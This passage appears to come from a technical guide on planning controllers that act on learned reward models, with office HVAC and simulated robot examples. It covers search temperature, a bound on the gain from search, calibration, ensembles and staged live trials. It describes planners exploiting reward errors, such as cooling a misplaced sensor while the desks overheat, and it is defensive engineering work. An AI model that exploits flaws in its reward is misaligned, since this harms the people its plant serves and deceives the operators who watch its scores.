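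The objective used to train the control policy can itself be wrong. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness by how evenly a junction served its approaches, and a gridlocked junction scored well because it served them all equally badly. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting. Their safety objective still gave odd results. At one intersection in Cologne, the policy trained directly on it let through 1,001 vehicles in an hour, compared with 1,994 under the unadjusted controller, and the average trip took 371 seconds instead of 55. Before using a control policy to judge a learned reward, engineers should check what the policy does as well as how it scores.

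The most dangerous simplification in the office simulator would be to give each room a single temperature. The sensor and the desks would then always have the same temperature, so no policy could produce a cool sensor in a warm room. Before starting the test, the engineers should try to produce every named failure deliberately in the simulator, for example by placing the wall sensor under the vent on a hot afternoon. If the simulated desks do not reach 27 °C while the sensor reads 23 °C, passing the test is no evidence that the reward is safe from that failure.

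## Setting how hard a planning controller may search

A planning controller is a good candidate for the first live use of a learned reward because the operator can switch off its search immediately. Engineers still have to choose how hard it may search, and a bad choice can make even a very accurate reward harmful.

### Predictive control with a learned objective

Model predictive control is the most common form of planning controller. At each step it looks for the allowed action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and engineers normally write that cost by hand. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, learned it from comparisons of recorded runs. They fitted the cost $\ell_\theta(\tau)$ of a run $\tau$ with the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the sign because a low cost is good. The controller then solves

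$$\min_\tau\ \ell_\theta(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x(t),\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\quad (x_k, u_k) \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the allowed combinations of state and action. Learning changes only the cost, so the limits still apply to every predicted plan, but a bad cost can make the plant behave badly within them. Krupa and colleagues warn that with a general learned cost, such as a neural network, nothing guarantees that the system will settle down at all.

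They tested the method on a simulated row of three masses joined by springs, with a controller that pushes the outer two. They used a formula in place of a person to compare runs. It ranked runs by how soon they settled and broke ties in favor of the smaller peak force.

| Cost learned from | Agreement on test pairs | Median settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Average peak force |
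|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 | Over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 20 pairs, the learned cost agreed with the labels more often than random weights did, but the controller took longer to settle. With 1,000 pairs, the controller settled sooner and pushed more than four times as hard. It could do so because force affected the labels only when two runs settled equally fast, and because Krupa and colleagues had removed the force limit for this test, though the limit would have to stay on real equipment.

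An older approach compares whole controllers instead of scoring individual runs. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) had a person compare closed-loop experiments while an algorithm proposed the next set of controller settings, up to 50 in each of two case studies. Some settings can make the plant unstable. Zhu and colleagues recommend interrupting such an experiment, and note that the person can still compare two unstable ones by how long each ran. Instability is acceptable in a simulator, but the risk of it on a real plant is a good reason to learn from existing records first.

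### Sampling plans and weighting them

Finding the exact best plan under a neural network reward is difficult, so many planners sample plans instead. The most relevant method here is Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car more than 1,700 laps around a dirt track, with a control loop running 40 times a second. Sampling-based planning therefore works on real hardware, at least when engineers specify the cost function themselves.

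*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a compact statement of the method. The planner produces its proposals by adding random noise to a nominal plan many times. After scoring them, it averages them, giving more weight to those with better scores, and executes the first action of the average. For a reward rather than a cost, the weight of proposal $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}},$$

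where $\hat J_i$ is its learned return and $\lambda$ is the temperature. This is the exponential tilt from the simulation tests, applied to plans at a single moment. A lower temperature means harder search. (Williams and colleagues call the same $\lambda$ the inverse temperature, so it is worth checking which way a given software setting runs.)

Suppose the office planner compares three supply-air temperatures on a hot afternoon for the room where the wall sensor sits under the vent. The reward model scores colder air higher.

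| Supply air | Score | Weight at $\lambda = 10$ | Weight at $\lambda = 1$ | Weight at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 2 | 37% | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 14 °C | 1 | 33% | 24% | Almost 0% |
| 16 °C | 0 | 30% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Executed average | | 13.9 °C | 12.8 °C | 12.0 °C |

At a high temperature the scores barely affect the action, and at a low one the planner simply does whatever scored highest.

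The effect of the temperature $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. If a refitted reward model gives scores twice as large, keeping $\lambda$ fixed has the same effect as halving it would have had with the old scores. Some planners therefore adjust $\lambda$ as they run. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026), for example, sets it from the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. This can keep the search strength steady when the scale changes, but entropy doesn't measure whether the scores are right.

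### What harder search did to the true return

Bakshi and Bose measured how search strength affects the true return, using only simulated tasks. In most experiments the planner predicted outcomes with the simulator itself, so that prediction errors could not cause a failure.

The proposals were 256 noisy copies of a 20-action plan from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The policy stands in for a baseline controller. Gentle search used $\lambda = 3$ and hard search used $\lambda = 0.01$.

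Two tasks involved simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. For each, the reward model learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the main tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. A deliberately noisy program labelled these pairs, agreeing with the true ranking on 86–88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, from clips shown side by side in random order. When they expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking about 97% of the time.

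The table gives the average true return and, for the arm tasks, the number of successful runs. For these results, the program gave 500 labels and humans gave 300.

| Controller | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program's labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Planner, equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
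| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

Harder search lowered the true return in every column when the reward was learned. The result was most extreme with the human labels. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all ten of its runs, but the planner built around it opened the drawer in none of its 20 runs at each temperature of 0.1 or below.

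The last row shows that hard search can be very useful with the right reward. The exception is Hopper, where hard search usually made the robot fall before the episode ended, even with the true reward, because a 20-step plan is too short to show the fall coming. Part of the loss on Hopper therefore comes from the planner rather than the reward.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 labels from the program, hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but still cut the plate return from 977 to 319. On the window task, hard search helped with any number of labels, raising the return from 295 with equal weights to between 375 and 392. Adding noise to the cloned plan did less harm there than in the other tasks, and using the learned reward to pick the better proposals more than made up for that loss.

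Two further experiments make it less likely that the result is specific to this set-up. When the planner predicted outcomes with a learned model instead of the simulator, harder search still cut the return, from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. A reward model that scored camera images was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the ordinary one (87% against 88%), but when the planner searched hard with it, it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

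The evidence is limited because most results are averages over ten runs, the human labels came from two people, and no experiment used a physical robot. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used Claude, an AI system, for the experiment code and the derivations, and that they reviewed all of it themselves. The central derivation is short enough to check by hand, but the experiments need independent replication.

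### The pairs that people could not tell apart

The reward model trained on the best labels was the worst target for planning, apparently because of ties. People labelled 300 drawer pairs and marked 55 of them as ties ("can't tell"). Bakshi and Bose retrained the reward model on altered versions of the same 300 pairs.

| Training pairs | Runs in which hard search opened the drawer |
|---|---|
| All 300, ordered by true return | 6 of 10 |
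| 245, after dropping 55 at random, ordered by true return | 6 of 10 |
| The 245 that the person could decide, ordered by true return | 0 of 10 |

The second and third rows have the same number of labels, all correct, but the third set lacks the close pairs. A planner's proposals are small variations on one plan, so choosing among them mostly means ordering close pairs. In one recorded run with the human-trained reward, the arm pulled about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it. Someone watching two clips of fumbling near a drawer can judge that to be as good as a near miss with the hand in the right place.

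Ties should stay out of ranking tests, but engineers should check what the tied pairs have in common before they let a planner choose among similar options. If office occupants cannot tell 23.0 °C from 23.4 °C, a planner that picks the wrong one probably does no harm. If the tied options differ in a way that decides success a minute later, as with the handle, the labellers need longer clips or a closer view.

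Held-out accuracy does not predict this, so the reward has to be tested on the planner's proposals. The drawer reward trained on the program's 500 labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its correlation with the true return across the proposals was 0.07. The Hopper reward had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward at individual steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 across the proposals.

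### A bound on what search can gain

Let the planner have $N$ proposals. Without search, each has weight $1/N$. With search, proposal $i$ has weight $p_i$, and $w_i = N p_i$ is the factor by which search changed it. Write $J_i$ for the true return, $\hat J_i$ for the learned return and $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$ for the error. Search changes the average true and learned returns by

$$\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,J_i, \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\hat J_i.$$

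The planner can compute $\hat\Delta$. The operator cares about $\Delta$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e).$$

The average error $\bar e$ can be subtracted because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero. An error that is the same for every proposal therefore does no harm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an average of products to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

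$$\Delta \ge \hat\Delta - \sigma_e\, s, \qquad \sigma_e = \sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

The true gain is at least the estimated gain minus the product of the error spread and the distance $s$. This distance measures how far search has shifted the weights on the proposals, and it is zero when the weights are equal. If the planner spreads all the weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ proposals, $s$ is $\sqrt{N/k - 1}$, so choosing the single best of 256 gives a distance of almost 16.

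The error spread alone cannot give a tighter bound. The worst case occurs when the reward overrates each proposal in proportion to the extra weight that search gives it.

### When the planner should not search

The same inequality limits the estimated gain. If $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is the spread of the learned scores across the proposals, then $\hat\Delta \le \sigma_{\hat J}\, s$, and the guaranteed gain satisfies

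$$\hat\Delta - \sigma_e s \le (\sigma_{\hat J} - \sigma_e)\, s.$$

When the error spread is at least as large as the score spread, the right-hand side is never positive. No weights can then guarantee a gain, so it is safest not to search.

The reward's scale is arbitrary, so the threshold is easier to use as a correlation. Bakshi and Bose convert the true return to the units of the score by a least-squares fit. If $\rho$ is the correlation between true and learned returns across the proposals, this gives

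$$\sigma_e = \sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

A guaranteed gain is then possible only if $\rho$ is positive.

If it is, some weights are better than others. Bakshi and Bose prove that the largest guarantee comes from

$$w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - b}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $b$ makes the average weight equal 1 and $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. These are called chi-squared weights, because $s^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from equal weights. They rise in a straight line with the score and are zero below the cutoff $b$, while exponential weights can pile up on one proposal very quickly. They come from a family that Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, introduced, which also includes ordinary MPPI. In *Sampling-Based Optimization for Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2022), the general weight is $(1 + (r-1)x)_+^{1/(r-1)}$,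 where $x$ is the score divided by the temperature and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Setting $r = 2$ gives the straight line, and as $r$ approaches 1 the formula becomes the exponential.

### Calibrating from 100 ranked pairs

The rule needs a value for the error spread. Bakshi and Bose estimate it by drawing 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, having someone rank each pair, and counting how often the reward ranks it the same way. If true and learned returns are jointly normally distributed, an agreement rate $a$ corresponds to a correlation of

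$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

Suppose the reward agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs. Then the estimated correlation is $\hat\rho = \sin(\pi/4) \approx 0.71$, and the error spread is $\sqrt{1 - 0.71^2} \approx 0.71$ standard deviations of the score. If agreement is 50%, the estimated correlation is zero, so the planner should not search.

The next table applies the bound to this case, with 256 proposals whose scores follow a normal distribution. Every figure except the distance is in standard deviations of the score.

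| Weights | Distance $s$ | Estimated gain | Possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 proposals | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 2.74 | −0.77 |
| Single best | 16.0 | 2.8 | 11.3 | −8.5 |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda s = 0.71$ | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Picking the single best proposal gains about 2.8 in score but risks an error of 11.3. Increasing the number of proposals to 1,024 raises the top score only to about 3.2 but doubles the possible error to 22.6. The number of proposals is therefore part of the search strength, and a faster computer that lets a planner sample more of them can make it less safe if the temperature stays the same.

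The bound is deliberately pessimistic. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the true return, the top-scoring proposal's true return would still be about 1.4 above average. The bad case is an error concentrated on the plan that the planner picks, such as blowing the coldest air at a badly placed sensor. A planner that chooses again every few minutes has many chances to run into that case.

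Bakshi and Bose tested this on 2,042 simulated states. When given the true error spread, the rule never chose weights that did worse than equal ones. Hard search with exponential weights gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. When the error spread was estimated from 100 pairs that a program ranked by true return, the calibrated rule lost at most 0.22 standard deviations at its worst state in 12 of the 13 settings.

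With 75 agreements in only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 66% to 82%. The lower end implies a correlation of about 0.48 and an error spread of 0.88, which calls for much gentler search. Using the lower end is safer, and Bakshi and Bose found that it reduced the losses further but gave up some of the gain.

Pooling states can hide a failure class. Suppose the reward agrees on 72 of 90 office pairs from ordinary rooms, but on only three of ten from the room with the badly placed sensor on hot afternoons. The total is again 75 out of 100, but 30% agreement in the bad room means a negative correlation, so the planner should not search there at all. The engineers should calibrate that room separately, with more than ten pairs.

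They also cannot measure the outcome of a plan that the plant never executed, a problem that a simulation study can avoid. The office evaluators would have to rank predicted afternoons, using desk temperatures from the building simulator, so the calibration can only be as accurate as those predictions.

### Comparing the safeguards

Bakshi and Bose compared several safeguards on the same tasks. The first row, with no safeguard, repeats the result for hard search with a single reward model.

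| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program's labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Chi-squared weights, ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
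| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated from 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

Changing the shape of the weights does little if the temperature stays very low. Bakshi and Bose found that, for the same distance moved, exponential and chi-squared weights led to similar true returns, so the chi-squared weights help mainly by moving less.

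An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same labels, five in this study. The cautious version scores each plan by the average of the five minus one standard deviation, which penalises plans whose scores vary between models. It worked very well on the drawer with the program's labels and poorly almost everywhere else, probably because search can fail in two ways. On that drawer task, harder search raised the learned return of the executed run while the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had reached unfamiliar states that the reward overrates. Separately trained models tend to give such states different scores. On the plate, and with human labels, the learned return of the executed run fell too. The plans apparently scored well when the planner chose them but failed when executed, and the five models gave them similar scores. This is Bakshi and Bose's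 interpretation, but it suggests a simple check. Engineers can log the learned return that the planner predicted and compare it with what the executed run earned.

Disagreement between the models is also a poor estimate of the error spread. It was too low by a factor of up to 2.8 because models trained on the same labels share errors.

Some planners use an ensemble in the opposite way, adding the uncertainty to the score. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this so that the planner tries plans whose scores are uncertain and people can label them. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed less data on average to reach good performance. It is meant for collecting labels, and using it to control a plant would be a mistake. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner inspired by it, which repeatedly samples new proposals around the best ones. It was the strongest optimiser they tried when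 given the true reward, but with the learned reward it scored 68 on the plate and never succeeded. Removing the bonus for uncertainty did not prevent the collapse, so the powerful search was enough to cause it.

The calibrated rule was the safest method, succeeding in every arm run in the table. With the human-labelled drawer reward, it succeeded by turning the search off, because the correlation was at or below zero in all five sets of calibration pairs. But the cloned policy, run without a planner, did better than the calibrated rule in four of the five columns, and the rule did better only in Hopper. On this evidence, calibration mostly prevents damage, and an operator who wants to improve on the baseline controller needs a better reward.

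If calibration rules out search, the plant should run the baseline controller's own action rather than an average of random variations on it. On Cheetah, averaging noisy proposals with equal weights earned a return of 233, while the cloned policy earned 412.

The theorem covers only the choice among proposals at one step, not what happens after the horizon or the states that the planner's own actions lead to. On the plate, hard search chose proposals that were better over the next 20 steps, but the loss came later. Averaging can also spoil good plans. If one proposal passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may hit it. This effect was small in the tasks Bakshi and Bose measured. Limits on the plant and a fallback controller must handle whatever the bound doesn't cover.

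### Labelling where the planner goes

The most effective remedy was to improve the reward using the planner's own runs. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer reward on 250 labeled pairs, let the planner use it, and then labeled another 250 pairs from the resulting runs. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search then returned 834 instead of 504, though it still failed in two of ten runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and all ten runs succeeded. That return is higher than the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as the result with 2,000 labels from the original data. They tested this on only one task.

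El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for predictive control in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, again using masses on springs and a formula in place of the person. They began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more, one at a time. In one method, each new pair compared a run of the current learned controller with a run of another controller from the same starting state. If the starting states differed, a person would nearly always prefer the run that began closer to the target, whichever controller produced it. The other method picked pairs from an existing pool, favouring those whose predicted outcome was uncertain and which differed from earlier pairs.

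With 40 labels, both methods performed about as well as a controller trained on 300. Judged by the formula over 200 starting states, the first method's controller was better 98 times and the second's 101 times. The saving in labels is somewhat overstated because El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained two versions at every round and kept the one with the shorter worst settling time, a choice that would require further comparisons from a real person. They note that the first method can get stuck because it has no mechanism for trying something new.

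On a plant, collecting such labels means letting the planner act on a reward that is known to be unreliable. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by labelling predicted runs. Its agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. People first explored the arena carefully, and a network learned to predict video of what would happen next. A contractor drew a curve of reward over time for each of 500 predicted runs with random actions. An optimiser then searched for 200 predicted runs that the reward model scored very high or very low, and the contractor labelled those too. If the reward model wrongly gave a run a high score, the contractor could correct the error before any agent acted on it.

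The final planner searched as hard as possible, sampling 128 plans and executing the first half of the one with the highest score. It still collected two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random actions. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Rahtz and colleagues counted 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events with their method, and nearly all of these were mistakes by the people who explored. Their comparisons all include the second round of labels, so they don't show how much that round contributed.

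The office engineers could do the same in the building simulator. They would run the planner at the search strength they intend to use, have evaluators compare the simulated afternoons, including the desk temperatures, and add those comparisons to the training data. They would then need to recalibrate with new pairs, because both the reward and the proposals' scores would have changed.

### A calibrator who shares the bias

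Most of the calibration results relied on a program that ranked pairs by true return, which operators don't know. When Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 drawer pairs themselves, the result depended on whose rankings were used. The reward had been trained on one author's labels. The planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when that author calibrated it, but it barely searched and opened the drawer every time when the other author did.

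Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs ties. The reward agreed with them more often on the remaining pairs, which were the easy ones. Correcting for the share of ties raised the first author's calibration to ten successes out of ten.

No correction of that kind removes a mistake that the calibrator shares with the learned reward. Suppose the calibrator ranks plans by the true return plus a personal error $u$. If $u$ is unrelated to the reward's error $e$, it lowers the agreement rate and makes the planner more cautious than necessary. If the two errors are positively correlated, agreement rises. The estimated correlation becomes too high once the covariance of $e$ and $u$ exceeds roughly half the variance of $u$.

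In the office, a technician who ranks simulated afternoons using the wall sensor's readings might agree with the reward on 90% of pairs. That gives an estimated correlation of 0.95 and an error spread of 0.31, so the planner would search hard. An evaluator who saw the desk temperatures might agree on 50% of pairs, and the planner would not search at all. The technician could rank a thousand pairs without finding the fault, because all the readings come from the same badly placed sensor.

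## Running the reward on the live system

The reward model can now receive live sensor readings. In the office, the engineers increase its influence in four steps.

| Step | What the reward can affect | What must hold before the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow scoring | Nothing | The reward has passed its tests on recorded data and in simulation, and its software cannot send commands |
| Advice | Actions that an operator approves one at a time | Live scores match scores recomputed from stored readings, and the engineers can explain the large disagreements with operators |
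| Control of one unit | One unit, within narrow limits | The fallback controller has taken over successfully in tests, and the stop rules are written down |
| Longer trial | More units, in more kinds of weather | The engineers can explain every stop, and no outcome measure is clearly worse than under the baseline controller |

None of the deployments described here was reported to include all four steps. They all used hand-written rewards, so they provide evidence about how to run a live trial but not about whether a learned reward is safe.

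### Shadow scoring

During shadow scoring, the baseline controller keeps running the plant while the reward model scores the live readings. The engineers can also run the planning controller in shadow, with the search strength they chose during calibration, and log the actions it would have taken.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow trial in a hotel. Every five minutes, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward computes how far to open each cooling unit's chilled-water valve. The policy has run in shadow on 104 units since 19 September 2026, and Ali and colleagues found no valve commands from it. Their tests also found that 78 of the 104 units reported the policy as active when the software was sending no commands. Checking for actual commands is therefore more reliable than relying on status labels.

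A simple check is to store the raw readings and recompute every live score from them offline. Any difference suggests a fault in the live software, such as a wrong unit or a late input. Timing errors are easy to overlook. Ali and colleagues found in testing that one version of their software computed the reward one step too early. Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, describe a related problem in a controller for data-analysis services on a computer cluster. Its reward combines the newly chosen settings with resource readings from before those settings took effect. In the office, pairing the current airflow with a ten-minute-old temperature would score the airflow on a temperature it had not yet affected.

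Sensor drift is harder to detect because the readings stay plausible. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found it by comparing two thermometers, one where water leaves a chiller and one in the common supply pipe. Their readings should match when only one chiller is running, because all the water in the pipe comes from it. They differed, and the gap jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. The office has no second sensor beside each wall sensor, so an engineer would have to carry a reference thermometer from room to room.

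A drift of half a degree could change the learned return by about 1.3 points, more than the one-point difference between the pleasant afternoon and the one with hot desks. This estimate comes from the four ranked afternoons in the office, where the return fell from 9 to 5 as the room warmed by 1.5 °C, or about 2.7 points per degree.

### Missing inputs and the closed valve

The hotel reward shows how much can depend on one input. For the larger cooling units it contains

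$$0.4\,C + 0.6\,E_r, \qquad E_r = \begin{cases} -\alpha(E - E^*) & \text{if } E \ge E^* \\ \beta(E^* - E) & \text{if } E < E^* \end{cases}$$

along with smaller penalties for moving and opening the valve. The comfort term $C$ runs from −1 to 0, $E$ is energy use and $E^*$ is the energy target. Ali and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because a positive value would reward the policy for using less energy than the target, and the easiest way to do that is to close the valve.

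Suppose $\beta$ were 1, and closing the valve brought energy use 0.8 below the target in the reward's units. The energy term would add $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and discomfort could subtract at most 0.4. Even at maximum discomfort, the total would be 0.08, compared with 0 for a comfortable room that used exactly the target amount. The reward would be highest with the valve closed and the room hot. Ali and colleagues give this possibility as a reason for their design but do not report that it happened in the hotel.

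During the shadow trial, the hotel's energy meter was awaiting repair, so the policy received no energy readings. If the software had replaced the missing value with zero, energy use would always have appeared below the target and the energy penalty would have disappeared. Ali and colleagues left the value empty and reported that they could not yet evaluate energy use.

A stuck sensor can be worse than a missing one. If the office wall sensor sticks at 23 °C, the reward model receives an ideal temperature all day. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found stuck sensors, sudden jumps, impossible values and mismatched units in their data. Their live system filled short gaps with recent readings. Engineers can do the same for a learned reward, but if no fresh reading arrives within a set time, the system should output no score and the plant should stay on the baseline controller.

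### Unfamiliar conditions and disagreement with operators

During shadow scoring, the engineers check each live reading against the coverage map of the logs. They look up how many labelled or logged examples exist for similar conditions and mark the score as untested if there are almost none. In the hotel trial, such a gap appeared immediately. The smaller fan-coil units had their fans off in 23% of live cycles, but the fans had always been on in the exported data. The policy had never trained on these units, and its commands to them swung between fully open and fully closed.

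Operators' judgements provide separate evidence. The office engineers can give a technician the desk temperatures but not the score, ask for ratings of half-hour periods as they happen, and compare the ratings with the scores. On the first hot afternoon in the room with the badly placed sensor, the score would be high while the desk logger read 27 °C. Shadow scoring can therefore detect the office's main failure class if that room has a logger.

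The engineers can also compare the actions the planner would have taken with those the baseline controller took. Small differences are mostly noise, so one of Ali and colleagues' metrics includes only differences of at least five percentage points in valve opening. It measures the share of these that go in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further when a room is too warm.

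A disagreement can have causes other than a faulty reward. When Luo, Paduraru and colleagues compared their agent's decisions with the old controller's, they found actions that the old controller took but the agent's constraints prohibited. The constraints were too tight, so the team relaxed them. Engineers should find the cause of each large disagreement before retraining anything, because refitting the reward to agree with operators could build the operators' mistakes into it.

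### Actions that nobody takes

Every step in a shadow log follows

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi_0(y_k), w_k),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline controller. The planner may have proposed another action $u$, but nobody measured $f(x_k, u, w_k)$. A longer shadow period only adds more records of the baseline controller's actions. In the office, the planner might propose full flow of the coldest air every hot afternoon for a month, and the engineers would still not know how it felt at the desks.

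A model can fill in the missing response, but one built from the same logs may get it badly wrong. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that predicted what would happen next from the seven most similar recorded situations. On some units this led to causal confusion, in which the simulator reproduced the old controller's tendency to open valves in hot rooms instead of the effect of opening a valve. In the recorded data, valve opening and energy use rose together, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.97, but in the simulator they moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units.

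Luo, Paduraru and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that predicted energy use. The old controller kept many settings constant, so the network predicted the records well without using the actions. They found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the expected one. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The network learned some of these effects only when trained on data from their own agent, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

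Shadow results can therefore justify letting the planner act within narrow limits, but they cannot show that it will improve anything. Ali and colleagues likewise say that their policy is fit to take control, but that only an active trial can show whether it performs better.

### Advice to an operator

In the next step, the planner recommends an action and an operator decides whether to carry it out. Some new actions now reach the plant, but only after a person has checked them. The engineers should log every recommendation, the operator's decision and reason, and what happened afterwards.

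The results cover only the recommendations that operators accepted. If operators accept 60 out of 100 and all 60 work well, the other 40 remain untested, and these likely include the most unusual ones. Under direct control, the system would carry out all 100. To get evidence about actions further from normal practice, the engineers can ask operators to approve some unfamiliar but harmless recommendations.

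Google began with this step. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended ways to save cooling energy. Operators said the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Google then gave the system direct control. Engineers specified its objective, which was to minimise energy use, and the networks only learned to predict the consequences of actions.

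The operators had also learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. This is useful, but if office operators copy the planner's best ideas, the baseline improves during the advice step and a later trial will measure a smaller benefit. The engineers should record such changes and compare the planner with the improved baseline, because that is the alternative to using the planner.

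Advice is also limited by how many decisions an operator can review. An operator can consider a new supply temperature every hour, but probably not a new valve position for every room every five minutes. A tired operator may approve everything, which amounts to direct control without the safeguards.

### Control of one unit

The office engineers then let the planner control one air-handling unit. The room with the badly placed sensor stays on the baseline controller, because calibration showed that the planner should not search there.

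Limits on the actions come first. Ali and colleagues' valve command can move by at most ten percentage points every five minutes:

$$\bar u_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(\bar u_{k-1} + \mathrm{clip}(u_k - \bar u_{k-1},\, \pm 10),\, 0,\, 100\big).$$

Here $u_k$ is the requested opening and $\bar u_k$ is the one the system executes. If the valve is at 30% and the policy requests 90%, the valve first moves to 40% and takes half an hour to reach 90%. This delay gives people time to react, but if the reward always favours an open valve, the valve will still end up open. The office planner therefore also needs a fixed range, for example within 1 °C of the supply temperature that the baseline controller would choose. Engineers should log both the requested and the executed action, since the plant responds only to the executed one.

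An interlock is a protective device or program that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. It must work even if the planner's software fails, and the planner must not be able to change its settings. At Google, the remote system checked each action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system then checked it against its own constraints. Two checks help little if both use the same faulty sensor. In the office, an interlock based on the wall sensor would not respond to a warm room if the sensor itself stayed cool, so the engineers should connect the interlock to a desk logger.

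The interlock also has to act early enough. If $r$ is the fastest plausible rise in temperature, $t_d$ the time needed to detect it and $t_f$ the time the fallback controller needs to stop it, the trip point is

$$T_{\text{trip}} = T_{\max} - r\,(t_d + t_f).$$

If the limit at the desks is 26 °C and the temperature rises by 0.05 °C per minute, the interlock should trip at 25 °C to allow five minutes for detection and fifteen for recovery.

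The engineers have to measure the recovery time in a test, because a baseline controller that has held rooms at 23 °C for years may never have had to recover from 25 °C on a hot day. Before the trial, they should move the unit to the edge of the planner's permitted range under supervision, trigger the handover and time the recovery. They should repeat this with the network cable unplugged and with the planner's computer switched off. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among their eight safety mechanisms, because a sudden change of settings at the handover can disturb the plant.

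### Stop rules

Stop rules, set in advance, define when the trial ends or pauses. They should use outcome measures and failure classes, because the learned reward may stay high during the failure the trial is meant to find. The planner should also stop if inputs are missing or an operator objects, and the operator should not have to prove a fault.

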